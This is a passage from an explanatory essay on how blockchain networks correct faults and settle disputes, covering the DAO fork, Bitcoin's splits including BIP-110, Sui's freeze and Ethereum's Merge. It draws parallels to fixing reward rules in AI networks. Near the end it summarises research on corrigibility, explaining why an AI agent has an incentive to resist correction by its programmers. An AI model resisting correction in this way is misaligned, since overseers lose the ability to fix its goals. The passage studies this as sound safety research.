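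Supporters of the fork pointed to the consequences of doing nothing. In IBTimes' *Soft fork vulnerability means a mining oligopoly cannot engage in censorship*, Buterin described the worst result as a thief getting away with more than $40 million, and the computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer warned of a struggle with attackers that could last months. Ethereum also planned to replace mining with stake, and *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) notes that someone with 5 per cent of all ether would then have had great influence over the network. People can also know that a result is wrong without a specification. Investors who bought a right to withdraw their own share had plainly not agreed that one member could withdraw everyone else's.

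Later events contradicted parts of both positions. The letter's author had predicted that any fork would permanently destroy confidence in Ethereum. Morris reported that by September 2016 Ethereum's market value was about 15 per cent below its level before The DAO's launch, but it was still the second-largest cryptocurrency. BitMEX found that investors had withdrawn 97.3 per cent of the recovered ether by November 2017.

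Arvicco's worry about precedent was tested that same month, when a user accidentally disabled a program that hundreds of Ethereum wallets depended on, locking up about 514,000 ether. Developers proposed another special change to release it, but about 55 per cent of the vote in a 2018 coin-weighted poll was against the change, and the ether stayed locked. The DAO fork had therefore not made rescues routine or established a consistent principle for them. A likely explanation for the different outcome is that the locked ether was only about half a per cent of the supply, and no thief was about to take it. Connections to influential people don't explain the difference, because the biggest loser in 2017 was a foundation led by another Ethereum co-founder.

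The fork's critics were right about the process. Ethereum Classic (2016) complained in its "Declaration of Independence" that the foundation had called the poll unofficial and then relied on it. Some of the people lobbying for the fork had money in The DAO, and Buterin was one of its curators, who were supposed to handle disputes and emergencies. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes the fork as an emergency intervention by a small, influential group, ratified when the wider network adopted it.

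The rescuers also ended up controlling other people's money. On the old chain, the volunteers still held the investors' coins. In August 2016 they tried to convert millions of them through four exchanges without announcing it. After exchanges froze most of the coins, the volunteers agreed to return them to the investors. On the new chain, about 75,000 ether from cases that were hard to settle was still unclaimed in January 2026. DL News' *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security* reported that the people in charge of it, including Buterin, would stake it and spend the income on security work.

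The attacker kept the stolen coins on Ethereum Classic, and by November 2017 they were worth about $60 million, more than the roughly $50 million that Kiffer and colleagues give for the original theft. In January 2019 somebody with enough computing power replaced the chain's recent blocks and took almost $500,000, as Ars Technica reported. Larger attacks of the same kind followed in 2020. Ethereum Classic (2025) still holds that immutability must be unconditional, but a promise not to edit the record offers little protection when so few miners defend the chain.

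### Faster corrections

Bitcoin's participants had dealt with a more obvious error in August 2010. Someone created about 184 billion bitcoins in one transaction, although the design allows only 21 million to exist. When the software added two enormous payments, the total passed the largest number it could store and rolled over, like a car's odometer, to a figure small enough to pass the check on spending. Bitcoin's creator, known as Satoshi Nakamoto, released a corrected program within about five hours and asked miners to abandon the bad block. By the next day the corrected chain was longer than the bad one. Unlike the DAO fork, this was a true rollback, and it removed about 50 blocks along with the false coins.

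In March 2013 Bitcoin split by accident. A new version of its software accepted a large block that the older version could not process because of an unknown database limit. Kiffer and colleagues estimate that developers intervened after about four hours. The new version's chain had more computing power, but the developers chose the old one because many merchants and users had not upgraded. Two big mining pools went back to the old software, which gave the old chain the majority of computing power. One of them, BTC Guild, gave up the rewards it had earned on the new chain.

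In the most recent of these cases, in May 2025, an attacker took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, by exploiting an overflow error in its code. About two hours later, Sui's validators began refusing transactions from the attacker's addresses. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, so those with just over a third can block it. Their refusal froze about $160 million, but the attacker had already moved some $60 million to Ethereum, where Sui's validators could not block transactions.

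Sui's freeze worked where Ethereum's soft fork would have failed, because Sui's validators blocked transactions from particular senders. They could read the sender's address without running the transaction, so they did no unpaid work. A week after the theft, validators with 90.9 per cent of the stake voted for an upgrade that moved the frozen money without the attacker's signature. It went to a wallet controlled jointly by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm. Critics such as the investor Justin Bons said the freeze was censorship and proved that Sui was centralized.

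| Incident | Time to response | Who had to act | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin overflow, 2010 | About 5 hours to a patch, a day to recovery | One lead developer and most mining power | No significant group |
| Bitcoin split, 2013 | About 4 hours | A few developers and two large pools | Some miners, briefly, over which chain to keep |
| The DAO, 2016 | 33 days | Several software teams, most miners, major exchanges | The minority that kept Ethereum Classic |
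| Cetus theft on Sui, 2025 | About 2 hours to freeze, 7 days to approve recovery | Over a third of stake to freeze; a vote of 114 validators to recover | Critics of censorship and central control |

### What made quick correction possible

The fastest responses needed only a few people to act. The harm was also easy to see, and a change to the ledger could still reach the lost or invented coins. All four cases ended in a correction, so they can't show how often such attempts succeed. The comparison with The DAO is also not quite fair, because its waiting period meant that nobody had to act within hours. Two other events test the pattern better.

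The blockchain Terra collapsed in May 2022, when its main tokens lost nearly all their value. The damage was obvious, and Terra's validators acted within weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2022) reported that 65.5 per cent of the vote supported launching a new chain. But the losses came from a fall in market prices, and no single account held the missing money, so the new chain could issue new tokens but could not restore the value of the old ones. By contrast, everyone knew exactly where the ether was in the wallets locked in 2017, and a small edit would have released it, but too many people opposed the edit. Undoing a loss therefore seems to require a reversible record and either agreement or a small group that can act alone.

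If the AI objective were wrong, Bittensor would meet the condition of having few decision-makers, because it has three keyholders. But an agent running on contracts that no one can alter might have no decision-makers at all.

A reward formula that pays for the wrong work is less likely to cause visible harm, because it leaves only valid payments on the chain. Nobody could seriously defend the creation of 184 billion bitcoins, but Bittensor's validators could have defended copying each other's scores with the argument in the attacker's letter, since they received exactly what the formula awarded. Anyone who called their behaviour a fault had to appeal to what the designers had wanted. A written statement of a reward rule's purpose would help in such disputes, although people could still disagree about whether the rule was serving it. The damage may also build up over months without becoming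 an emergency on any particular day.

That delay makes the record harder to reverse. Miners and validators sell their rewards, so after a few months many of the misdirected tokens would belong to buyers who had done nothing wrong. Editing balances also can't recover wasted computing power or recall a badly trained model that people have downloaded. In most cases, a network could realistically change only what it pays for in the future. Even Ethereum Classic's declaration would allow this, since it forbids reversing past transactions but permits protocol upgrades.

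## What happens when the participants disagree and the network splits?

A change that applies only to the future can divide a network as badly as one that rewrites the past. Bitcoin has had two serious disputes of this kind, over the size of its blocks from 2015 to 2017 and over non-payment data in 2026. In both, a group of users set a date after which their nodes would reject blocks from miners who did not signal support for the group's change. The first group got its change, but the second ended up on a chain that almost nobody mined.

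### The block-size dispute

Bitcoin's nodes rejected any block larger than one megabyte, a limit that Nakamoto had added in 2010. This meant the network could process only a few payments per second, and as blocks filled up, users had to outbid one another in fees. One side, which included large mining companies and payment firms, wanted to raise the limit so that Bitcoin would stay cheap to use. The other side, which included most of Bitcoin Core's developers, objected that bigger blocks would make nodes more expensive to run, so fewer people would check the rules for themselves, and miners and big companies would have more control. Raising the limit also required a hard fork. From August 2015, supporters of bigger blocks released several programs with a higher limit, starting with Bitcoin XT, but none gained enough support for the new limit to take effect.

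In December 2015 Core developers proposed Segregated Witness, or SegWit, which added capacity through a soft fork. It moved signatures into a part of the block that older nodes don't receive, so a block could hold roughly twice as many payments while the part that older nodes checked stayed under one megabyte.

Miners could signal for SegWit from 15 November 2016, and activation required the usual 95 per cent of blocks to signal support. In May and early June 2017 only about 30 per cent did, according to LearnBitcoin's *BIP 148 (UASF)*. Signals were supposed to show whether miners were ready, but Bitcoin Magazine's *BIP 148 and BIP 149* reported that people increasingly treated them as votes, and that some miners seemed to be using theirs as a bargaining chip.

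The pseudonymous developer Shaolin Fry considered this an abuse. To get around it, Fry (2017) proposed in *BIP 148* that from 1 August 2017 until SegWit locked in, nodes would reject every block that did not signal for it. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Miners Miss the First BIP 148 "Deadline"* called the date an ultimatum.

The ultimatum put more pressure on miners than the number of nodes supporting it would suggest. Bitcoin nodes follow the valid chain with the most computing work behind it. Nodes enforcing BIP 148 would never switch to the other chain, but nodes that ignored BIP 148 would still accept blocks that complied with it. If the BIP 148 chain overtook the other one, these nodes would switch to it, and miners on the other chain would lose every reward they had earned since the split.

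Nakamoto's original Bitcoin paper gives the chance of this happening. If a branch has a share *q* of the mining power, less than half, and is *z* blocks behind, the probability that it ever draws level is

(*q* / (1 − *q*))^*z*.

A branch that has 30 per cent of the mining power and is six blocks behind has a 0.6 per cent chance of catching up. With 2.5 per cent of the mining power, the chance is about three in ten billion. Both figures apply only if nobody changes sides. In practice, miners who feared losing their rewards might have joined the smaller branch, making it more likely to win.

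Meanwhile, 58 companies negotiated a compromise, the New York Agreement of May 2017. By their own count, the signatories included miners with about 83 per cent of the computing power, but Bitcoin Core's main developers did not sign. The plan, known as SegWit2x, was to activate SegWit with an 80 per cent threshold and then, within six months, double the basic block limit to two megabytes through a hard fork.

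The first half of the plan worked. A proposal called BIP 91 let miners with 80 per cent of the computing power reject blocks that did not signal for SegWit, and from 23 July 2017 every block had to carry the signal. These blocks also met the BIP 148 requirement, so the nodes enforcing it had nothing to reject when their deadline came. SegWit went into effect in August. Supporters of BIP 148 credit the deadline, but the companies had already agreed to activate SegWit, and nobody can know what they would have done without it. The deadline probably explains at least why miners acted in July and not later in the year.

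Some supporters of bigger blocks launched Bitcoin Cash on 1 August 2017, without waiting for the second half. This hard fork had an eight-megabyte block size limit and did not include SegWit.

SegWit2x's organisers had scheduled their own hard fork for mid-November. Some signatories withdrew from the agreement, although miners still marked most blocks to show support for it. On 8 November, the organisers cancelled the fork and wrote that they had not built enough consensus for it.

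### Why most of the mining power did not settle it

Miners with a majority of the computing power can enforce a soft fork but not a hard fork. A node that limits blocks to one megabyte rejects a two-megabyte block no matter how much computing power went into producing it, so to raise the limit, the miners would also have needed exchanges, shops and wallet users to install new software.

They also needed people to buy the coins they earned. A miner's expected income per unit of computing power is proportional to

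*R* × *P* / *D*,

where *R* is the number of coins per block, *P* is the coin's price and *D* is the difficulty of the puzzle. Immediately after a split, *R* and *D* are the same on both chains, so only the price differs. If the new coin sells for a fifth of the price of the old one, a miner who moves to it gives up 80 per cent of their income. Over time each chain adjusts its difficulty, and miners who care only about income spread out until both chains pay equally well. With prices of 1 and 5, the cheaper chain would end up with a sixth of the mining power. Mining power therefore tends to follow the price, whatever miners have said they would support.

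In October 2017, before the SegWit2x coin existed, the exchange Bitfinex began selling claims on each of the two coins that the split would produce. The claims on SegWit2x traded well below those on the original. The low price exaggerated traders' doubts about the coin itself, because the claims would become worthless if the fork never happened. But miners deciding which coin to mine had to consider both risks, and the organisers could not promise that anyone would buy the new coins at a good price.

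The mining majority delayed SegWit for about eight months, then brought it in without a split by agreeing to BIP 91. Miners could prevent a soft fork or speed one up, but they could not make other people use a coin.

### BIP-110 and the chain that stopped

The later dispute was about what Bitcoin is for. Transactions can carry data unrelated to payments, such as images, and since 2022 people have stored large amounts of it in Bitcoin's blocks. In October 2025 a new version of Bitcoin Core greatly relaxed its default limit on one kind of data field. The same month a developer using the name Dathon Ohm drafted a proposal for a soft fork that would restrict such data for a year.

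*BIP 110* (Ohm, 2025) argued that the fee for storing data goes to the wrong people. A miner receives it once, but every node operator has to download the data, and many store and serve it indefinitely without payment. Operators may also find some of the stored images objectionable. And because data competes with payments for space, it makes payments more expensive. The proposal would ban continuous pieces of data longer than 256 bytes, along with several transaction formats that people used to store data.

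Critics had practical objections, and Ohm conceded some of them. Users could still cut a file into small pieces or disguise it as something else, so the rules were partly meant to signal that such storage was unwelcome. The rules would also temporarily disable features reserved for future upgrades. In rare cases, people with unusual wallets might be unable to spend their coins or even lose them, although coins that existed before activation were exempt. Critics also objected on principle. Black, in *The Bitcoin Softfork That Tried to Police "Junk Data"*, wrote that the proposal rested on the idea that a transaction can violate Bitcoin's principles because its data has a second possible meaning. Anyone who accepts that idea has to decide which meanings are legitimate. Ohm answered that the rules left payments alone and would expire after a year unless people chose to replace them.

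Ohm set the signalling threshold at 55 per cent, or 1,109 of 2,016 blocks, arguing that the problem was urgent and the change temporary. The threshold mattered only for early activation. From block 961,632, nodes running the proposal would reject any block that did not signal for it, as BIP 148 nodes would have done. Ohm also removed the BIP 9 outcome in which an attempt fails for lack of support, so the software could only activate the change or stop receiving blocks.

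According to Murch, who wrote Bitcoin's current proposal procedure, just under 2.5 per cent of blocks carried the signal in the last signalling period before the deadline. Todd examined the software before the split and predicted in *BIP 110 code review* that its users would most likely end up on a separate coin with little or no mining power. Users of Bitcoin Knots, the node program that included the change, saw a warning that the upgrade had broad community support and that going back to older software would not reject it. Todd criticised this warning, and older software was in fact enough to stay on the majority's chain.

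Bitcoin split on 8 August 2026, when nodes running BIP-110 rejected blocks that lacked a required signal, even if those blocks contained only ordinary payments. The proposal's data limits were not due to apply for several more weeks. The BIP-110 branch gained two blocks and stalled. The next day, Atack (2026) proposed changing the proposal's status to closed in *BIP 110*, a thread on the developers' mailing list. Murch replied that the main chain had grown by 134 blocks in the meantime and that the branch's only miner had quit. Greg Tonoski, who continued to accept payments on the branch, objected that about 18,000 nodes were enforcing the new rules.

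Murch also moved to dismiss Luke Dashjr, one of the volunteer editors who process proposals. Dashjr had written the original draft of BIP-110 and publicly supported it. Murch's *Motion to remove Luke Dashjr from BIP Editors* (2026) cited a breakdown of trust with the other editors and the effort to turn the failed soft fork into a hard fork. According to The Defiant's *Bitcoin's BIP Editors Remove Luke Dashjr Two Days After BIP-110 Fork Stalled*, the editors removed Dashjr's access about 26 hours after the motion, although they had no written procedure for this. Dashjr called the accusations false. The removal shows that a few people can control an important office in a network without an owner, but it did not prevent Dashjr from writing software or anyone else from running it.

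Supporters restarted the branch 23 days after the split. They replaced the mining algorithm, so that existing Bitcoin mining machines could not mine on the branch, and cut the maximum block size to 300 kilobytes. The temporary soft fork had become a hard fork, so even nodes that had followed BIP-110 needed new software.

In the autumn of 2026 the branch's developers were still working on it and writing up its rules. In *Draft BIP*, Dashjr submitted a specification of the new algorithm to Bitcoin's proposal process, with more documents to follow. Dashjr says the branch is the real Bitcoin and calls the majority's chain "Spamcoin", because on 8 August the majority's miners broke a rule that BIP-110 nodes were enforcing. But by that reasoning, any group could make its chain the real Bitcoin by adding a rule that everyone else was going to break.

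### What keeps a minority branch alive

Mining difficulty is the most immediate threat to a small branch. Bitcoin sets the difficulty so that its miners together find a block about every ten minutes, and adjusts it only once every 2,016 blocks. A branch that leaves with 1 per cent of the mining power starts with a difficulty set for a hundred times as much, so until the next adjustment each block takes 1,000 minutes on average, or nearly 17 hours.

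| Share of mining power | Average time per block | Time for 2,016 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 4 weeks |
| 10% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 20 weeks |
| 1% | 16 hours 40 minutes | 3.8 years |
| 0.15% | 4.6 days | 25.6 years |

The first adjustment would not fix the problem either, because Bitcoin limits each adjustment to a factor of four. A branch with 1 per cent of the mining power would go from 1,000 minutes per block to 250, then to about 63 and 16, and would return to ten minutes only after the fourth adjustment. That would take about five years.

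The last row of the table is the BIP-110 branch, which Dashjr estimates had about 0.15 per cent of the earlier mining power. The branch started, through bad luck or poor planning, at block 961,632, the first of a new adjustment period, so it had to mine all 2,016 blocks at the old difficulty. It produced eight blocks with the old algorithm before the restart. The miners who had signalled for BIP-110 had just under 2.5 per cent of the mining power and would have produced about 80 blocks in that time, so most of them evidently did not stay. In Atack's thread, the developer Anthony Towns pointed out that at one block every four weeks, the branch would need about 150 years to reach an adjustment.

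A branch can avoid stalling by changing its difficulty rule before it splits off. Bitcoin Cash cut its difficulty by 20 per cent whenever blocks arrived far too slowly. If its coin was worth a tenth as much as a bitcoin, about ten cuts made mining it as profitable as mining Bitcoin. The rule kept the chain running, but miners learned to stay away until the difficulty dropped and then rush in, which produced long gaps followed by bursts of blocks. Bitcoin Cash replaced the rule in November 2017. Ethereum already adjusted its difficulty with every block when it split in 2016, so Ethereum Classic recovered in two days.

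Making the puzzle easier still leaves the smaller chain open to attack, because miners on the larger chain have the same machines and can return to overwhelm it, as attackers did to Ethereum Classic. Dashjr gives both this risk and the stall itself as reasons for changing the algorithm. The restarted branch changed its algorithm and also made its first puzzle about four million times easier, because it could no longer count on any specialised machines. The new algorithm protects it from Bitcoin's existing miners, but a chain with so little computing power could be cheap for someone else to attack.

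Miners also need somewhere to sell their coins. Exchanges listed Bitcoin Cash on the day of the split, and Ethereum Classic had a market within four days. Even a willing exchange would find a stalled chain hard to list, because exchanges usually wait for several blocks before they accept a deposit. At 0.15 per cent of the mining power, six blocks would take nearly four weeks. Difficulty and price therefore affect each other, because few miners will work for coins they can't sell and exchanges have little reason to list coins that people can barely transfer.

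The branch also has to deal with replayed transactions, payments copied from one chain to the other, which caught ether holders unprepared in 2016. Bitcoin Cash required a different form of signature, so its payments were invalid on Bitcoin. SegWit2x planned no compulsory protection because its supporters saw it as an upgrade of the whole network. BIP-110 nodes stayed connected to nodes on the majority's chain, which Todd noted would help payments spread to both chains. The danger is greatest for people who want to use the smaller chain, because when they spend a cheap coin they may also give away a valuable one. On 20 August, Faridi (2026) reported in *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal* that the planned revival had renewed concerns about the lack of replay protection.

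Developers and users matter for longer. Bitcoin Cash started with several development teams, mining companies that supported it and businesses that accepted it. The BIP-110 branch had developers and thousands of nodes, but node counts are weak evidence of support because one person can run many nodes cheaply. Node operators put pressure on miners when they refuse coins they would otherwise have bought or accepted as payment. An exchange that refuses a chain can therefore cost that chain's miners far more than thousands of hobbyists can.

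### When a correction divides an AI network

A split lets people who reject a new rule keep the old one and their existing tokens. This is a form of what the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit", which means leaving an organisation rather than trying to change it from inside. The possibility of exit restrains a majority, because those who leave may take skills, money and customers with them. It also protects people when a small group takes control, as in 2020, when users of the blockchain Steem moved to a copy called Hive.

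If the change corrects a harmful objective, however, a split leaves the uncorrected version running. How much this matters depends on who the fault harms. If a network's reward formula pays miners for useless answers, most of the harm falls on people who buy the token or the answers, and those who stay on the old branch have at least chosen to accept it. But if the formula rewards agents for defrauding strangers, the victims never chose either branch. A correction adopted by 95 per cent of the miners might greatly reduce such fraud, but it would do much less good if one remaining copy of the system could cause most of the damage.

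Bitcoin's difficulty rule slows a small branch because Bitcoin uses a puzzle to decide who adds blocks. An AI network whose blocks arrive on a fixed schedule has no such puzzle, so the remaining copy could still produce AI work on its first day with 1 per cent of the AI miners, provided enough of the computers that add blocks came with it. It is more likely to fail for lack of money, because its miners must pay for computing and need buyers for their tokens or their work. Someone who already has a copy of the model's weights can run it without any network.

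A split can also make the original network harder to correct, because fewer critics remain if those who first recognise a bad objective move to a corrected branch. Hirschman warned of a similar effect in organisations whose most demanding members leave first. Bitcoin may be an example. No proposal to raise its block size limit has come close to adoption since Bitcoin Cash split off, although people who think the limit is right would not consider this a loss.

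Running two versions side by side does not reliably show which objective was better. Bitcoin Cash's blocks have mostly stayed far below its size limit because fewer people use it, so it provides little evidence of how Bitcoin would have coped with larger blocks. An AI network that split over a scoring rule would have the same problem. The branches would have different miners and customers, so if one branch produced better work, the cause might be its miners rather than its rule.

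A minority that wants to correct an objective can threaten to leave, as the supporters of BIP 148 and BIP-110 did. The threat works only if the majority would lose something. In 2017, miners risked losing their rewards and splitting a market they depended on, and most had already agreed to SegWit in return for bigger blocks. In 2026, the majority's chain continued almost unchanged when the dissenters left. In an AI network, large customers or the owners of scarce computing power could make such a threat credible, but people who only run nodes probably could not.

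## Can a change pass when powerful participants lose by it?

Ethereum's Merge is the clearest case of a network adopting a rule that ended the income of the people who ran it. Miners' machines had produced every block since the network's launch. The miners had been earning about 13,500 new ether a day, worth roughly $20 million, according to Haig in *New PoW Ethereum Fork Plunges 75% Amid Flurry of Problems*. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum stopped paying them, and validators with ether at stake began adding the blocks instead.

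*EIP-3675* (Kalinin, Ryan and Buterin, 2021) specified Ethereum's switch from proof-of-work to proof-of-stake. The new software removed miners' block rewards and rejected any mined block after a cut-off. The cut-off was set as a total amount of mining work because, with a block number, an attacker with a minority of the computing power could have mined a separate chain of easy blocks up to that number. A dishonest validator could then have continued from there.

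Miners had few ways to resist. If they stopped mining early, reaching the cut-off would take longer, but developers could lower it. If they attacked the chain, developers could name a block as the last mined one, although Kalinin and colleagues warned that this would seriously interrupt the network. Miners could also keep the old chain running, but updated nodes would ignore it, and the issuers of the largest dollar-backed tokens had said they would honour only those on the staking chain. The Ethereum Foundation's *Mainnet Merge Announcement* (2022) told miners they didn't need to do anything, since mining would no longer be possible.

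### The difficulty bomb

Ethereum's developers began preparing for this within days of the network's launch. Five days after it, Tual (2015), in *Ethereum Protocol Update 1*, announced that the mining puzzle would get harder from block 200,000, with the extra difficulty doubling every 100,000 blocks. Miners would hardly notice for about a year, but a few months later the puzzle would be too hard for anyone to solve and the chain would freeze. People called this the difficulty bomb. Tual expected it to guarantee a hard fork within 16 months, at which point the developers could introduce staking.

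On most blockchains, people who dislike a hard fork can keep running their old software and carry on as before. Ethereum's difficulty bomb took away that option because the old software led to a frozen chain, so even people who wanted to keep mining needed a new release.

Staking was not ready after 16 months, and it took several more years. A freeze would have hurt users as much as miners, so everyone had a reason to postpone the bomb each time it came close. By the autumn of 2017, the average gap between blocks had doubled to about 30 seconds. *Gray Glacier Upgrade Announcement* (Beiko, 2022) lists five earlier postponements and announces the sixth and last.

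| Upgrade that postponed the bomb | Date | What else miners had to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantium | October 2017 | Block reward cut from 5 to 3 ether |
| Constantinople | February 2019 | Block reward cut from 3 to 2 ether |
| Muir Glacier | January 2020 | Nothing |
| London | August 2021 | Destruction of part of each fee |
| Arrow Glacier | December 2021 | Nothing |
| Gray Glacier | June 2022 | Nothing |

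The bomb therefore failed to enforce a timetable, but it gave developers bargaining power over miners. Three of the six postponements were bundled with a cut to miners' income, so miners could not reject the cut without also rejecting the postponement. *EIP-1227* (SmeargleUsedFly, 2018) proposed removing the bomb permanently and restoring the reward to 5 ether, but it failed.

Bitcoin Magazine called Ethereum's difficulty bomb coercive because it forced miners and users to accept the developers' hard forks. Anyone could remove the bomb by changing a few lines of code, as some miners eventually did. But, as on Tezos and Polkadot, objectors then had to persuade others to run their version.

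### The fee change of 2021

Miners had already fought one change to their income. Until August 2021, users bid for space in Ethereum's blocks, and the miner kept the whole bid. A proposal called EIP-1559 split the payment into a base fee, which the network destroys, and a tip for the miner. The software raises the base fee when blocks are more than half full and lowers it when they are emptier, so users can see the current price instead of guessing it.

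Developers could not win miners over by giving them the base fee. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020), an economic analysis of the proposal, explains why. Suppose the base fee is 10 and a user is willing to pay only 6. If miners received the fee, the user could pay 10 and the miner could privately refund 4. The base fee would then have no effect, and the old auction would again set the price. Destroying the base fee prevents this because the miner never receives the money to refund.

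The same analysis reports that six of the nine miners who answered a questionnaire said they would not implement the change under any circumstances. The sample is tiny, but miners also organized against the change. In March 2021 a group led by Red Panda Mining asked miners to move 51 per cent of Ethereum's computing power to a single pool, Ethermine, for 51 hours from 1 April. Chandler reports in *‘Educational Show of Force’ Fails as New EIP Quells Ethereum Miner Discontent* that Ethermine's share stayed at about 20 per cent.

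The threat may have been a bargaining tactic. Some of the protesters had turned to a proposal to raise the block reward to 3 ether and then lower it in steps to 1. Its author said the protest was more about getting attention and starting a serious discussion. The increase never took effect. Meanwhile, Buterin published a plan for a faster move to staking that needed only one honest miner to begin. CoinDesk's *Valid Points* interpreted the plan as a warning to miners. The Merge still took another 18 months, but miners now knew that a fight over fees might end their remaining income sooner.

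In principle, miners with 51 per cent of the computing power could have taken control of the chain by rejecting everyone else's blocks. But they would have had to push the base fee down to zero and then keep every block no more than half full to escape it. Any member of the group could have earned more by filling a block completely, so the group would have had to punish members who did. Many miners also owned ether, or machines whose value depended on it.

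The change took effect with the London upgrade on 5 August 2021. Blockworks reported that the network destroyed more than 2,400 ether, worth $6.7 million, within hours. *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (2022) found that users' median waiting time for transactions dropped significantly. But Ethermine had already introduced software for front-running (placing trades ahead of other people's to profit from them), which it said was to make up for the coming loss. Miners could accept the new rule and still recover some of their income at users' expense.

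### A replacement that was already running

Ethereum's staking system, the Beacon Chain, had been running for more than 21 months when the Merge took place. It started on 1 December 2020 as a separate network alongside the mined one. According to Ethereum's own account, *The Merge*, it did not process ordinary payments at first. Its validators only had to agree on which validators were active and how much each one owned. A failure would have cost the validators money without stopping anyone else's payments.

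Developers then rehearsed the whole switch on public test networks. Every operator had to run two programs together, one for staking and one for transactions, and could choose among several independently written versions of each. Even so, the foundation's final announcement included urgent fixes to some of these programs and a temporary reward of up to $1 million for finding a critical bug.

The parallel chain also created a group with a strong interest in the change. By September 2022 validators had staked more than 13 million ether, over a tenth of the supply, and they could not withdraw it until a later upgrade. Ordinary holders gained as well, because the Merge reduced the creation of new ether by more than 87 per cent. Small groups facing large losses often organise better than large groups expecting small gains. Ethereum's miners organised, but the network could now produce blocks without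 them.

### Where the miners went

A group of miners removed the difficulty bomb and kept the old system running as a new network, ETHPoW. Its coin lost three-quarters of its value in the first day, falling to about $12. The team had also carelessly chosen a network identifier that another project was already using. Haig calculated that ETHPoW had about 8 per cent of Ethereum's former computing power and was paying out coins worth 0.8 per cent of what Ethereum's miners had received. A machine on ETHPoW therefore earned roughly a tenth of its old income.

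*The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) gives a lower figure for the day of the Merge, about 5 per cent of Ethereum's earlier computing power. Many more miners went to Ethereum Classic, the branch left over from the 2016 split, whose computing power rose about sixfold. At the peak, other networks together gained at least 41 per cent of the power that had been mining Ethereum. After five months they still had at least 12 per cent of it, although mining paid only about an eighth as much as before. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, moved their graphics processors to AI and other computing work, and both reported heavy losses.

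The Merge cut Ethereum's own energy use by an estimated 99.95 per cent, but the total saving was smaller because some of the mining machines kept running elsewhere. An AI network that stops paying for a harmful kind of work could face the same problem, because its miners would still have their equipment and might find another buyer for that work.

### When the losers hold the votes

Ethereum's miners produced the blocks, but mining gave them no formal vote on the rules. They had also known since the first week that the developers intended to replace them. A change is harder to pass where stake gives people votes and the reward rule decides who accumulates stake. The people who do best under the rule can then protect it by keeping what they earn and voting with it. They don't have to buy or borrow enough votes to seize control, as they would in a hostile takeover.

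**Illustration, with invented numbers.** An AI network pays for long answers, whether or not they are correct. Group A is good at producing long answers. It has 40 per cent of the stake, which grows by 5 per cent a month. Group B has the other 60 per cent, which grows by 1 per cent a month, and wants to pay for accuracy instead. After *t* months, B still has a majority if

60 × 1.01^*t* > 40 × 1.05^*t*.

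Solving for *t* gives

*t* < ln(1.5) / ln(1.05/1.01) ≈ 10.4.

| Month | A's stake | B's stake | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 60.0% |
| 6 | 53.6 | 63.7 | 54.3% |
| 12 | 71.8 | 67.6 | 48.5% |
| 24 | 129.0 | 76.2 | 37.1% |

B has about ten and a half months to notice the fault, agree on a better rule and win a vote. If the network requires a two-thirds majority, B lacks the votes even on the first day and would need support from members of A who hold a sixth of A's stake. A high threshold protects minorities from hasty changes, but here it keeps the faulty rule in place while A, which benefits from the rule, gains stake. After about 28 months, A has two-thirds of the stake and can change any rule without B's help.

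Turnout can make the problem worse, because A's members have more money at risk and may follow the votes more closely. If 90 per cent of A's stake votes and only 50 per cent of B's does, A wins 36 to 30 at the start.

The growth rates are deliberately steep, since 5 per cent a month is about 80 per cent a year. If A's stake grew by 1 per cent a month and B's by half a per cent, B would keep its majority for almost seven years. Miners also sell much of what they earn to pay for electricity and equipment, and the buyers get the votes. Under ordinary staking, relative shares stay about the same if everyone keeps their rewards staked. As CoinDesk explained in 2021, Ethereum validators earn something like interest on their stake and can earn substantially more only by staking more. The danger comes from rules that pay some groups at a higher rate, as rules that reward particular skills or hardware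 do by design.

A's members might still support the correction if it made their tokens more valuable. If it reduced the growth of their holdings from 5 to 1 per cent a month, after a year they would have about 37 per cent fewer tokens than under the old rule, so the price would have to be 59 per cent higher for them to break even. Some might expect such a difference if customers were leaving because of the bad answers. Others could sell before the price fell.

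Networks can reduce resistance from powerful participants by deciding on a change before anyone has grown rich from the old rule, or by compensating those who lose, as Bittensor did when it protected some existing payouts while rewriting its reward rule. Bittensor's keyholders could also impose a correction without a stakeholder vote. This would keep stakeholders who profit from the old rule from voting the correction down, but the quality of the correction would then depend on the keyholders' judgement.

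### Corrigibility in agents and networks

AI researchers study a related problem in individual systems. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if left alone, but only 10 if its programmers give it a new goal, because it will then be working on something else. By its present goal, the agent would lose 90 units, so it has reason to prevent the change even without a survival instinct. It may understand that the programmers chose the wrong goal, but this makes no difference unless the goal itself gives weight to what they intended.

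Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to tolerate being switched off, avoid deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and make sure that any new systems it built were also correctable.

One proposal was to compensate the agent, by its own measure of success, for exactly what it loses when someone corrects it. In the example, the agent would lose 90 units, so it would get 90. If it got less, it would still have an incentive to prevent the correction, and if it got more, it would have an incentive to cause one. Even with exactly 90, it would have no reason to keep the means of correction working. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined solved the whole problem. Compensation in a network can create a similar bad incentive, since people may take up a harmful but profitable practice if they expect a generous payment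 for giving it up.

Like such an agent, a network with an entrenched reward rule has an objective that makes itself harder to replace. In the illustration, paying for long answers gives more votes to people who profit from long answers, even if nobody plans it.

But the agent has a single goal and could direct all its abilities towards one plan for resisting correction, whereas a network's participants have various goals. Group A's members may also use the network's answers, or dislike being paid for useless work. They can change their minds, accept compensation or leave, and newcomers can buy stake and vote against them. Ethereum's miners had other coins to mine, and they failed to act together even when their income was at risk.

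Soares and colleagues could assume that the programmers were the right people to make corrections. A network is a harder case in this respect because opposing participants may each claim to be correcting the rule, and nobody has the authority to decide between them. A network that accepted every proposed correction would be easy to capture, so it needs some resistance to change. Corrigibility is therefore an incomplete standard for judging a network.

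### AI agents as voters

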